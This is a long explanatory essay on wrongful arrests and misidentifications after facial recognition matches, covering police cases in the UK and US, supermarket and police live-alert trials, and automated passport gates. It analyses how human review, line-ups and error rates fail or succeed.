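A search of the national database had matched Choudhury to security footage of the burglar. His photograph was in the database because police had arrested him in 2021, after somebody assaulted him on a night out, and then released him without further action. Choudhury, who is suing the police, said that the man in the footage looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard, and that they shared little except curly hair. He also offered evidence that he had been at work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but police detained him anyway, according to Antena 3's *L-a confundat algoritmul*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's report.

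Thames Valley Police apologised for his distress but maintained that the arrest was lawful. Attack of the Fanboy's *AI facial recognition technology wrongly targets innocent citizen* quotes the force as saying that the arrest was based on the investigating officers' "own visual assessment" after the software's match. The force added that the software had provided intelligence but "did not determine the arrest", and that racial profiling played no part.

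If that account is accurate, the human review happened but failed. The account also misses the reason for requiring corroboration. As in Mayfield's case, the search had picked Choudhury because he resembled the suspect, so an officer who saw the same resemblance learned almost nothing new. His whereabouts that day were separate evidence, which police could have checked before going to his door. In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, his solicitor, Gould (2026), lists the distance from the crime and Choudhury's lack of any conviction among the warning signs that officers ignored. The distance alone proves little, because burglars can travel, but it gave police a good reason to make a phone call first.

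One arrest can't show that the algorithm's bias was to blame. Software with equal error rates across ethnic groups would still sometimes confuse two Asian men, and the police have not published the score, the threshold or the rest of the candidate list. Biometric Update reports that the inspectors could not be certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. Forces often kept too few records to tell how well they were using the searches, let alone which wrong matches their reviewers had accepted. The inspectorate wants the chiefs' council to specify by the end of 2027 what forces must record.

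## Wrongful arrests in the United States after a human check

British police have published little about how officers compared Choudhury with the burglar. Three American arrests are better documented because two of the people arrested, Angela Lipps and Robert Dillon, have sued, and police and prosecutors have answered reporters' questions about the third case. In all three, people considered the software's result before the arrest, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. Many details of Lipps's and Dillon's cases come from their lawsuits, so they are allegations, some of which police dispute.

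| | Angela Lipps | Robert Dillon | Jalil Richardson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, April and May 2025 | Trying to lure a child from a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, November 2023 | Selling a stolen car in Jacksonville, Florida, April 2025 |
| Distance from home | About 1,200 miles | More than 300 miles | Nearly 400 miles |
| What the software returned | Her social media photograph, as a possible lead | A "93% match" | An "85% match" |
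| Who considered it | An investigator in West Fargo, then a detective in Fargo | A sergeant, the investigating officer, a witness and a judge | Investigators, two witnesses and a judge |
| Evidence against it | Bank records, a neck tattoo | The culprit was a regular customer; Dillon has a long facial scar | Work timesheets |
| Time in custody | About 163 days, partly over an unrelated matter | One night | 83 to 86 days |

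### A lead that one police department dropped

In spring 2025, a woman used stolen identities and forged cards to take money from banks in Fargo and West Fargo. A West Fargo investigator ran the photograph from one of the forged cards through software from Clearview AI, which searches pictures collected from the web. According to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, the search returned a social media photograph of Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee.

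FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports that, according to the lawsuit, West Fargo police considered the lead but did not seek a warrant. Lucas Heck, a Fargo detective, received the same lead and sought one. If this account is right, the two departments differed in how much other evidence they wanted, not in how well they compared faces.

Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, said his detectives had also wrongly assumed that the software's search included surveillance photographs of the woman in the banks. It used only the card. A forger can put anybody's picture on a card, so even a correct match would have identified only the person pictured, not the person who used the card. The reports don't establish whether the face was Lipps's own or a lookalike's. Either way, the useful comparison was between Lipps and the woman in the bank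 footage. Lipps says they differed in build and facial features, and that she has a neck tattoo the other woman lacked.

Police arrested a Tennessee woman on 14 July 2025, while she was babysitting, after a facial recognition match linked her to thefts. No witness from the banks had identified her, according to the complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. Her lawyer later produced bank records that supported her claim that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts, and she left jail on 24 December. She says she lost her home, car and belongings in the meantime. The match may not explain all of her time in custody, because part of her detention in Tennessee also concerned probation violations from earlier, unrelated conduct.

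The city and Heck deny that he presented Lipps as positively identified or that he failed to investigate further. They say that investigators used other methods alongside the search, and that the arrest may have been wrong but did not break the law. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, they accept that Fargo police had no written policy on facial recognition and gave no in-house training in it. After the case, the department stopped using leads from West Fargo's system and added oversight of facial recognition leads.

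### How "93%" reached a judge

Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, is suing with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) recounts the investigation almost day by day.

In November 2023 a man in a McDonald's repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next morning an officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on the restaurant's computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe that a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office used these pictures for the search. The sergeant emailed the investigating officer to report "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. That number was a similarity score, not a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. The lawyers also believe that the sergeant did not disclose how many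 other candidates the search had returned, or how they had scored.

The officer telephoned Dillon the same day. Dillon recalls saying that he had never visited Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose, and the officer replying that he was convinced it was him. Over the following weeks the officer had, or could easily have obtained, several pieces of evidence that did not depend on comparing faces:

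- The restaurant manager had described the man as a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away.
- Number-plate cameras in the county had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.
- The man had apparently ordered online or through an app, which would have left an account or payment record. According to the complaint, police never asked for it.
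- Older security footage might have shown the regular customer more clearly, but nobody looked for it.

The number-plate result is fairly weak evidence, because a driver can borrow a car or miss the cameras. The manager's description is much stronger, because someone could hardly be a regular at a restaurant 300 miles from home without leaving some sign of the journeys.

In January 2024, another officer showed the manager six photographs. The manager wrote that she was "100%" sure of number two, which showed Dillon. She had seen the man that night, but she had been busy working and had not heard everything he said to the girl. No one showed the photographs to the girl.

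A judge signed the arrest warrant on 1 August. According to the complaint, the application mentioned the 93% match and the manager's choice but left out the plate search, the phone call, Dillon's home town and the fact that the culprit was a regular, so the judge could not have noticed the contradictions. Police arrested Dillon on 26 August 2024. He spent the night in custody, then pledged the title to his truck to get bail. Prosecutors dropped the case in October.

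Jacksonville Beach police responded that only the state attorney's office, the local prosecutors, decides whether to proceed with a warrant. Sheriff T.K. Waters, whose office had run the search, said he would probably kick out an officer who came to him with only a facial recognition hit. But the investigating officer also had a witness who was certain. The main question in this case, as in Richardson's, is whether such a witness should have counted as further evidence.

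### Two witnesses and an 85% match

In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville paid $30,000 for a car in a supermarket car park and learned it was stolen when he tried to register it, according to Atlanta Black Star. The seller had shown him a fake Georgia identity card. Investigators ran the seller's face from car park footage through facial recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, as a match.

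The buyer and the buyer's brother then picked Richardson from a photo line-up at separate times. Both had spent about half an hour with the seller. The state attorney's office defends the arrest in Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*. It says an 85% match and two eyewitness identifications were enough for probable cause, the legal standard for a warrant, and a judge agreed at the time.

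Richardson learned of the warrant when he called police to his home about an unrelated disturbance. By his own account in Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*, he spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and then about 50 in Jacksonville. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* gives the Jacksonville period as 53 days. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026, after his lawyer gave them timesheets showing that he had been at work in North Carolina on the day of the sale. Richardson says police never contacted him before the arrest to find out whether he had been in Florida. He says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children as a result of the case.

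The sheriff's office objects to calling this a machine's mistake. It says facial recognition is one of many tools and is used only to find a possible suspect, and it points to the two witnesses. It also rejects any assumption that the technology discriminates by skin tone. In its statement, the office calls the similarity score "a probability rating" of how similar two patterns are, which could be misread in the same way as "93% match" was in Dillon's case.

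### Why the line-up repeats the search

The two eyewitness identifications were not independent of the machine's match. If the police had instead found Richardson through an anonymous tip, the tip and the identifications would have been nearly separate pieces of evidence. An innocent man named in a tip has no particular reason to look like the culprit, so a witness who picks him from among five other innocent men has probably done so by chance.

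A face search picks someone who resembles the culprit, as in Choudhury's case, so a detective's own comparison adds little. Police then choose the other people in the line-up, called "fillers", for their resemblance to the suspect. As Dillon's lawyers point out, this makes the suspect almost bound to look more like the culprit than the fillers do, even if he is innocent. A witness who honestly picks the closest face will pick him and repeat the software's error.

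A hypothetical example shows how much weaker the line-up becomes as evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance before the line-up that the suspect is guilty, and a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. In a fair line-up of six, the witness would pick an innocent suspect about 10% of the time. Suppose this rises to 50% when the innocent suspect is a lookalike found by the software.

| How police found the suspect | Chance of guilt before the line-up | After one witness picks him | After two witnesses pick him |
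|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous tip | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Face search | 20% | 23% | 26% |

The 50% is a guess, and a witness with an excellent memory would reject a lookalike more often than that. The calculation also assumes that the two witnesses err independently, but the resemblance that misleads one would probably mislead the other, so the second choice would add even less. The buyer and his brother had a good look at the seller, which would normally make them valuable witnesses, but both chose the wrong man.

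Dillon's lawyers report that witnesses picked the wrong person from a photo line-up in more than half of the known American cases. In some of the others, an officer confirmed the software's match. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 after an officer compared the faces and judged that they matched. Parks spent ten days in jail, although he had been miles away at the time of the crime and had an alibi that police could have verified.

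Evidence that can show where someone was, such as a bank record or a timesheet, helped clear Lipps and Richardson. This evidence does not depend on whether the person looks like the culprit.

### The right face and the wrong man

A case from Jacksonville shows that a facial recognition search can lead to a wrongful arrest even when the software and the reviewer both identify the face correctly. McConvey (2026) reports in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that an offender posed on the dating app Skout with two Facebook photographs of another man. Police investigating the online solicitation of a child searched for the face and identified the man in the photographs, a 38-year-old father whom reporters call Nick.

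Payne (2026) reports in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* that Florida police arrested a father who had committed no crime. He lost his freedom and $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter. A judge later ordered the record of his case expunged, but a police report remained.

The mistake behind this arrest was to infer that Nick was using the account because the photographs showed Nick's face. Perfect face recognition software or a forensic examiner with unlimited time would not have prevented the arrest, because both would have correctly identified Nick in the photographs. Checking the inference requires evidence about the account, such as where its user logged in or which phone they used. The Fargo detectives faced the same problem, because the face on a forged card did not prove which woman had used it.

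Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops*, reports that the lead officer relied on the technology instead of investigating fully, although she did not act dishonestly. Prosecutors therefore kept her off the Brady List, a roster of officers whose credibility in court is in doubt. A spokesman said the list is generally for officers who have been dishonest or have been arrested, "not for mistakes". That purpose is reasonable, but a defence lawyer in a later case would not learn from the list that an officer had once wrongly treated a match as proof.

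### How many cases there are

The latest count of wrongful arrests in the United States is at least 16, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research and advocacy group. Her count appears in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, published on 29 September 2026. The ACLU counted 15 in its July complaint. Earlier, Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said Richardson's arrest was at least the 14th.

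These totals differ partly because cases keep coming to light, sometimes years later. Police acting on a request from Maryland arrested Kimberlee Williams, who lives in Oklahoma, in June 2021, but her case became public only in April 2026. The totals also depend on which cases are counted. The ACLU counts arrests that followed an incorrect result, so a case like Nick's, in which the face match was correct, might not qualify. The true number is probably higher than any published total, because a suspect may never find out that police used a face search. Nate Freed-Wessler of the ACLU says police sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI.

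These counts don't give an error rate, because American police publish no national total of face searches or of the arrests that follow. Sixteen wrongful arrests would be 1% of 1,600 such arrests, but only 0.01% of 160,000. The list also can't show whether face searches lead to more wrongful arrests than tips or ordinary eyewitness evidence do. Schwartz says that most people on the list are people of colour, and that Black people are the largest group. This is consistent with the unequal false match rates that the British laboratory found, but it could also reflect whom police search for most often.

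Dillon's lawyers say that in every case they describe, police made the arrest without meaningful independent corroboration. But the list leaves out cases in which a detective checked an alibi and dropped the suspect, because those did not end in a wrongful arrest, so it does not show how often corroboration fails.

A Washington Post investigation from January 2025 started from police records instead of known mistakes, examining 23 police departments that had detailed records of their face searches. It found that 15 of them had arrested people identified by the software without having any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy. One such arrest was enough to include a department in the 15, so the figure doesn't measure the share of arrests that lacked evidence, and departments that keep good records may not be typical. Still, the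 findings show that such arrests were not limited to the few cases that ended in lawsuits. The reporters also reviewed the eight wrongful arrests then known and concluded that basic police work, such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos, would probably have cleared most of those people before they were arrested.

### What Detroit now requires

Many departments already tell officers that a match is only a lead. The policy in Jacksonville Beach required any action to rest on the agency's "own identity determination" and not solely on the search, but it didn't explain what that involved. Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could reasonably have believed that a line-up met this requirement.

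In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after a false face recognition match and a photo line-up, and held him for about thirty hours. He sued, and under the settlement of June 2024 the police may not arrest someone based only on a face search, or on a face search followed by a line-up. They also may not put a person in a line-up after a face search unless independent and reliable evidence links him to the crime. The settlement also requires training for officers and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. According to the ACLU, Indiana also forbids arrests based only on a match and a line-up.

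On the facts in the complaint, this rule would have blocked Dillon's warrant. It would probably have blocked Richardson's too, although the sheriff's office mentions unspecified "other information" in that case. But police would sometimes have to leave a crime unsolved because a correct match was their only evidence, for instance when a stranger steals from a shop and leaves no trace except the footage.

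A rule requiring supporting evidence also doesn't cover evidence against a match. The officer in Dillon's case looked for independent evidence by requesting number-plate data. The data didn't support the match, and he left it out of the warrant application. A judge can weigh a match properly only if the application gives the image quality, the number of other candidates and any evidence police found against the match.

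### A match against a birth certificate

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has an app called Mobile Fortify that lets officers photograph someone's face in the street and search government databases for the person's name and immigration status. According to a Department of Homeland Security document that the news site 404 Media published in 2025, people cannot decline the scan.

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media that ICE officials described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said they also told the committee that an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicates the person is not a citizen. This is Thompson's account rather than the text of a rule, and it doesn't show how often officers act that way.

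An officer has some reason to be careful with a birth certificate, because it has no photograph and can't prove that the person holding it is the person it names. But the officer could compare it with other records, or call a relative or an employer. If the app has returned a lookalike, those checks could reveal the error.

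## Live alerts in shops and streets

Live facial recognition runs an identification search on everyone who passes a camera, whereas an ICE officer using Mobile Fortify chooses whom to photograph. The gallery for a live search, often called a watchlist, contains people whom a shop or police force wants to find. A match sets off an alert, and somebody has to decide what to do before the person walks away, a deadline that detectives don't have when they search for a face after a crime.

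The reviewer of a live alert has the advantage that the person is present and can answer questions. Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* describes an alert halfway through a press conference by the state's police commissioner. The software had matched a woman in the crowd to someone in a gallery of about 4,000 people, and officers approached her because she was wanted for failing to appear in court. Speaking to someone is a good way to check a match, but when the match is false, innocent people have to explain themselves because they look like somebody else.

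### Two staff in a New Zealand supermarket

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket co-operative, tried live facial recognition in 25 stores from February to September 2024. Each store kept its own gallery of people who had been violent, threatening or otherwise seriously harmful there, and of their accomplices. Two trained staff had to verify a match before anyone acted on it. The country's privacy commissioner, Michael Webster, held an inquiry and found that the trial complied with privacy law, partly because of this check.

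The counts below come from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, except for those in the last three rows. Those come from Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024), which summarises an evaluation by the analytics firm Scarlatti.

| | Number | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Face scans, including repeat scans of one person | 225,972,004 | – |
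| Alerts | 1,742 | 100% |
| Confirmed matches | 1,208 | 69% |
| People approached | about 870 | about 50% |
| Wrong person approached | 9 | 0.5% |
| Wrong person asked to leave | 2 | 0.1% |

The average store had an alert about once every three days. Staff were therefore not overwhelmed, but they also got little practice.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner does not explain what happened with the other 534 alerts. Staff probably rejected many of them as false matches, which was the purpose of the check. In other cases the person may have left before anyone looked, or nobody may have recorded the result. The published figures therefore don't establish what share of errors the check stopped. If all 534 were false matches that staff rejected, and the nine wrongful approaches were separate from them, the check stopped 534 of 543 errors, or 98%. If only 50 were false matches, it stopped 50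 of 59, or 85%.

The number of errors that got through is also uncertain. Staff usually discover that they have confirmed a wrong match when they approach the person, but they confirmed over 300 more matches than they made approaches, so any mistakes among the rest probably went unnoticed. Sagen, in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a critical guest post for a civil liberties group, quotes the inquiry report's estimate of up to 13 failures of the check. These include approaches to the wrong person and approaches made before two people had verified the match. In another 31 cases, staff approached someone but did not record whether the match was right, and in 73 the notes did not make clear whether they had approached anyone. Sagen adds these to get 117 "potential" failures. The total is a fair measure of the poor record-keeping, but most of the 117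 may have been correct matches.

Scarlatti attributed all nine wrongful approaches to a failure in the human process, but in each case the software had first matched the wrong person. Blaming the staff makes sense only if everyone accepts that the software will regularly produce false matches and that the staff are there to catch them.

### What the stores changed

During the trial, Foodstuffs raised the threshold from 90% to 92.5%. *Facing the future*, a summary of the inquiry by the law firm Simpson Grierson, says the change followed two misidentifications. The threshold is a similarity score, although the Office of the Privacy Commissioner describes it as the "likelihood of the images matching". The results show that the two differ, because every alert scored at least 90% but staff confirmed only 69% of them.

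Foodstuffs also retrained staff and changed its verification process, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the higher threshold. Under the current rules, described in Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the threshold is 93%, and two authorised staff must confirm that the faces are "reasonably identical" before anyone acts on an alert. This wording is unfortunate because it also describes the faces of two different people who look alike.

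The second person adds more if they judge independently, which the rules do not require. In the tests by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers accepted 21% of the hardest false matches. If two such people judged separately and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only about 4%. If the second always agreed with the first, the figure would still be 21%. Even with separate judgements, the figure would probably be above 4%, because a lookalike can fool both people, as happened with Richardson's two witnesses. Requiring two confirmations also loses some correct matches. If each person recognises 90% of real offenders, both may recognise as few as 81%.

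The evaluation estimates that the system reduced serious harm in the trial stores by 16%, or about 100 incidents. Around half of the reduction came from staff approaching known offenders, and the rest from deterrence. This benefit seems to outweigh the harm of nine wrongful approaches, but the estimate is somewhat uncertain. Sagen points out that the stores without the system stopped reporting regularly, so the evaluator had to rely more on changes over time. She also quotes the evaluator's judgement that the technology most likely increased the chance of a false approach because staff approached more people.

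### Rite Aid's alerts

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used live facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020, with far weaker controls. According to a December 2023 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, Rite Aid had put tens of thousands of people in its gallery, often using blurred pictures from security cameras or employees' phones. It had not tested the software's accuracy before using it and taught staff little about false matches.

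According to the complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers around the shop, told them to leave, accused them in front of friends and family, or called the police. In one incident they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

A single image in Rite Aid's gallery set off more than 900 alerts in five days, at more than 130 stores in cities as far apart as New York and Los Angeles. One person could not have visited all those stores in that time. Employees saw only the alerts in their own store, but head office could have found the faulty image by counting how often each image matched. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking false matches.

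Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had ended the programme, which it called a pilot, more than three years earlier. It settled the case and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance.

Even two careful people can do little with a picture that is too poor to compare with anyone, but Foodstuffs' design limits this kind of failure. Stores do not share their galleries, so a bad picture can cause trouble in only one of them. Under the 2026 rules, two staff must check a picture's quality before adding it, and a quarterly review looks for entries that cause too many false matches. But Sagen reports that the inquiry faulted Foodstuffs for not checking for low-quality images before the trial, and listed this among four causes of a serious misidentification.

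### Errors per scan and errors per alert

Western Australia Police Force ran a trial from June to October 2026, with cameras on or near marked police vehicles. The force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives final figures of 1,380,882 faces scanned, 292 alerts and nine incorrect alerts. The force divides the nine errors by the number of scans to get an error rate of 0.00065%. Dividing them by the number of alerts gives 3.1%.

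Both calculations are correct. The rate per scan is useful to someone deciding whether to walk past the van, because it shows that a false alert is very unlikely on any one pass. An officer who has just received an alert needs the rate per alert, which was about one error in 32. The officer can learn little from a low rate per scan about whether that alert is right, since nearly all the scans were of people who never set off an alert.

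The choice of denominator can also reverse a comparison between two systems.

| | Western Australia: incorrect alerts | Foodstuffs: wrong people approached | Foodstuffs: all unconfirmed alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 9 | 9 | 534 |
| Per million scans | 6.5 | 0.04 | 2.4 |
| Per 100 alerts | 3.1 | 0.5 | 31 |

Foodstuffs had a lower error rate per scan than the police, whether we count only wrongful approaches as errors or assume that every unconfirmed alert was a false match. Per alert, its error rate was a sixth of the police rate on the first count and ten times the police rate on the second. The supermarket's nine errors are those left after human review, while the police figure counts incorrect alerts and does not show how many of those people officers approached. Rates per scan also make a supermarket look more accurate, because its cameras scan the same shoppers repeatedly. Foodstuffs'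 cameras made about 43,000 scans per store per day, surely many more than the number of customers.

A third rate, errors per approach by staff, is more relevant to someone who has been stopped. The campaigning group Consumer NZ put it at one in 175 when only five misidentifications were known. With nine, it is about one in 97. None of these rates applies equally to everyone, because a regular shopper who resembles somebody in the gallery may set off an alert on every visit.

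As in the casino example, the share of alerts that are wrong depends on the crowd. At the Perth Royal Show, police scanned 223,749 faces and got 15 alerts, or one per 15,000 scans. Elsewhere they got one per 4,200. If false matches were as common per scan at the show as in the trial overall, one or two of the 15 alerts would have been wrong, or about 10%, compared with under 3% at the other locations. These percentages are estimates because the force has not published the number of incorrect alerts at the show. Officers should therefore be more sceptical of an alert at a family event than in a place where wanted people are common.

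Some correct alerts identified people who were not wanted criminals. The trial led to 122 arrests, and 146 of the people it identified were registered sex offenders whom officers spoke to as part of managing them. An alert alone does not justify an arrest, and the force instructs officers to consider the similarity score, the two images and conditions such as lighting before they approach someone.

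People can apply such instructions very differently. Biometric Update's *Cops made poor training wheels for AI in UK face biometrics trials* reports that the share of matches officers found credible ranged from 33% to 100% in a British police trial of 2018–19. The software has improved since then, but an officer still has to make the same judgement about a moving person.

### When the person shows identification

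Te Ani Solomon, a Māori woman, was shopping at a Foodstuffs supermarket in Rotorua in April 2024 when staff told her she had been "trespassed", or formally banned. According to Waatea News' *Facial recognition fails tech and ethics tests* (2024), they were looking at a picture on a phone of a different Māori woman, who was wearing a cap. Solomon showed them identification and tried to reason with them, but Indian Weekender's *Foodstuffs Sorry After AI Misidentifies Maori buyer As Shoplifter* quotes her as saying that it "didn't seem to change their mind".

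*Supermarket facial recognition trial* (Conchie, 2024) reports that the store called the incident a "genuine case of human error". Solomon believes she was a victim of racial discrimination. In December 2024 she was pursuing a case at New Zealand's Human Rights Review Tribunal, according to RNZ's *Woman wrongly kicked out over Foodstuffs facial recognition fail* (2024). Her case alone can't show whether the system makes more errors with Māori customers. The software's developers had not trained it on New Zealand's population, and the commissioner relied on human checks to deal with any remaining bias. He also told Foodstuffs to start monitoring how skin tone affects accuracy and staff responses.

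Showing identification may not help a customer much in a shop. A driving licence proves her name, but it can't prove that she isn't the woman in the picture unless the store knows that woman's name. Under Foodstuffs' current rules, a gallery entry includes a name only if the offender gave it or the store obtained it some other way. Without a name, staff have to rely on comparing the faces, which they have already decided match. A colleague who hasn't seen the alert could compare them independently, or the store could check where the customer was during the original incident.

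Police usually know the name of the person they are looking for, so showing ID should be much better evidence on the street than in a shop. But it did not quickly end the stop of Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with a group that tries to prevent knife crime. In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's cameras near London Bridge station wrongly matched him with a man in the force's gallery. By his account, officers kept him for 20 to 30 minutes, asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, even though he had shown them several identity documents.

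Several documents in one name, with a photograph that matches the man holding them, are strong evidence of who he is, although a wanted man may carry someone else's papers. A fingerprint check would be stronger evidence, but it would require an innocent man to give police more biometric data to correct their own system's error.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, took the Metropolitan Police to court. They argued that the force's policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police for that reason in 2020. In 2026 the High Court rejected the challenge, finding that the Metropolitan Police's September 2024 policy did not give officers too much freedom. The judges reached no conclusion on racial discrimination, because Thompson's lawyers had barely argued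 it. The case was about the policy for using the cameras, so the judges also did not decide how much proof of identity an officer must accept before letting someone go.

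## Passport gates that admit travellers without an officer's decision

A passport gate has an easier task than a camera that searches for wanted faces in a shop or street, where people may be looking elsewhere. Because the traveller claims an identity by presenting a passport, the gate makes one comparison instead of thousands. It compares her face with the clear frontal photograph on the passport's chip while she stands still and looks into a camera. An honest traveller whom the gate rejects usually loses a few minutes. These conditions make the passport gate the strongest case for letting a machine's decision stand in routine use.

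### From the passport chip to the open gate

Noyes and Hill describe the sequence. *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015), by the European Union's border agency, Frontex, adds technical detail.

1. A reader checks that the chip is genuine and that its data agree with the printed page, then copies the photograph from the chip.
2. A camera films the traveller. Software finds the face in each frame, straightens it and looks for a usable picture.
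3. The software compares that picture with the chip photograph. If the score is below the threshold, it tries again with a new picture until one matches or the time runs out.
4. After a match, and if the other checks raise no alarm, the gate opens. Otherwise the traveller goes to an officer.

The repeated attempts in step 3 help honest travellers who blink or look away, but they also give an impostor several chances. If each attempt had a false match rate of 0.1% and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would give about a 1% chance of at least one false match. The real increase is smaller because all ten pictures show the same face. An operator should therefore measure the error rate for a whole visit to the gate as well as for a single comparison.

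Officers review the gate's rejections but only monitor its acceptances. Under the guidelines, a monitoring screen must show the overall result of each face check and should show the two photographs. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* notes that an officer can intervene and override the system. But the gate can admit a traveller before an officer has compared the photographs, so this monitoring is not human review.

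### What Europe requires of the software

Frontex sets a maximum false match rate of 0.1%, and at that threshold the false non-match rate should not exceed 5%. It advises border agencies to have an independent laboratory or official body test the software instead of relying on the supplier's figures.

A newer requirement applies to the EU's Entry/Exit System, which records the border crossings of visitors from outside the EU on short stays. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) requires a false non-match rate below 1% for faces at a false match rate of 0.05%. eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the system, must measure the system's accuracy at least monthly, using data from real border crossings. The decision sets these limits but contains no results from airports.

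Software can now do much better than either limit. The mid-ranked Iris ID algorithm in NIST's 2026 test missed only slightly more same-person pairs than the Entry/Exit System allows, at a false match rate 500 times lower. Accuracy may be lower at a badly lit gate than in a laboratory, but the result suggests border agencies could tighten their thresholds without stopping many more honest travellers.

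The way agencies measure false matches can make a gate look safer than it is. Frontex recommends comparing each traveller's live picture with the passport photographs of the previous ten travellers, until the agency has at least 30,000 comparisons. Many of these pairs will differ in sex or age. If half the pairs are of opposite sexes and the software never confuses those, an overall false match rate of 0.1% means a rate of 0.2% for pairs of the same sex.

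Real impostors also have a reason to look like the passport's owner. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* explains that modern passports are difficult to alter, so an impostor may use the genuine passport of someone who looks like them. According to Frontex's glossary, false acceptance rates are normally calculated on the assumption that impostors are "passive", meaning that they make no special effort to resemble the owner.

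Live records can't show how many real impostors a gate has admitted, because the gate records each one as a successful match. The European Commission acknowledges a version of this problem in its decision, calling the same-person comparisons "assumed" because an impostor might be among them.

### The officer whom the gate replaces

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues tested thirty officers at the Sydney passport office. Students approached the officers' desks as applicants. For each student, the officer had ten seconds to look at a laptop photograph of either that student or somebody else. On average, officers accepted 14% of the wrong photographs and rejected 6% of the right ones.

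This test was easier than real work in several ways. The photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers chose each wrong face from a diverse group of 17 students of the same sex. In a second test, officers and students compared new photographs with pictures taken two years earlier or with official identity photographs. The two groups together recognised only 70.9% of same-person pairs but rejected 89.4% of different-person pairs. Officers took much longer than students but were not reliably more accurate overall.

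On a standard face-matching test, the officers averaged 79.2%, against 81.3% for the general population, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experience didn't predict accuracy on any of the tests. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't improve because they rarely find out whether their decisions were right. Individuals differed from one another much more than the two groups did. Across the Sydney tests, some people made no mistakes, while a significant proportion scored below 70%.

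The participants routinely checked applicants in person, but they issued passports, so the results may not apply exactly to border officers. Mueller and colleagues describe a less discouraging study by Wirth and Carbon, in which German passport officers outperformed novices, though those who had been in the job longest tended to do worse. Initial training may have helped the officers.

### A hundred thousand travellers

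These figures allow a rough comparison of gates and officers, but someone has to guess how many travellers are impostors. According to *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, the true scale of the problem at the UK border is unknown, partly because records of arrivals are inadequate. The calculation below makes these assumptions:

- Ten of the 100,000 travellers carry someone else's passport.
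- The gate performs exactly at the European limits, and the impostors make no special effort to resemble the passports' owners.
- An officer makes the same errors as the officers in the Sydney desk test, accepting 14% of impostors and rejecting 6% of honest travellers.
- The officer's errors are unrelated to the gate's, and the officer ignores the gate's rejection when judging a face.

| Who decides | Impostors admitted, of 10 | Honest travellers rejected | Travellers an officer sees |
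|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 1.4 | 6,000 | 100,000 |
| Gate alone, 2015 limits | 0.01 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Gate alone, Entry/Exit System limits | 0.005 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Gate, then officer for rejections, 2015 limits | 1.41 | 300 | 5,010 |
| Gate, then officer for rejections, Entry/Exit System limits | 1.40 | 60 | 1,010 |

The officer admits about 140 times as many impostors as the gate does on its own. That comparison favours the gate, because its false match rate is based on random strangers, while the researchers in Sydney chose the most similar face from a small group. But the gap is so large that the gate would probably still admit fewer if both faced the same impostors.

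The last two rows describe how gates really work, and there the security advantage disappears. An impostor whom the gate rejects gets a second chance with the officer. If *g* is the share of impostors the gate accepts and *h* the share the officer accepts, then:

share of impostors admitted = *g* + (1 − *g*) × *h*

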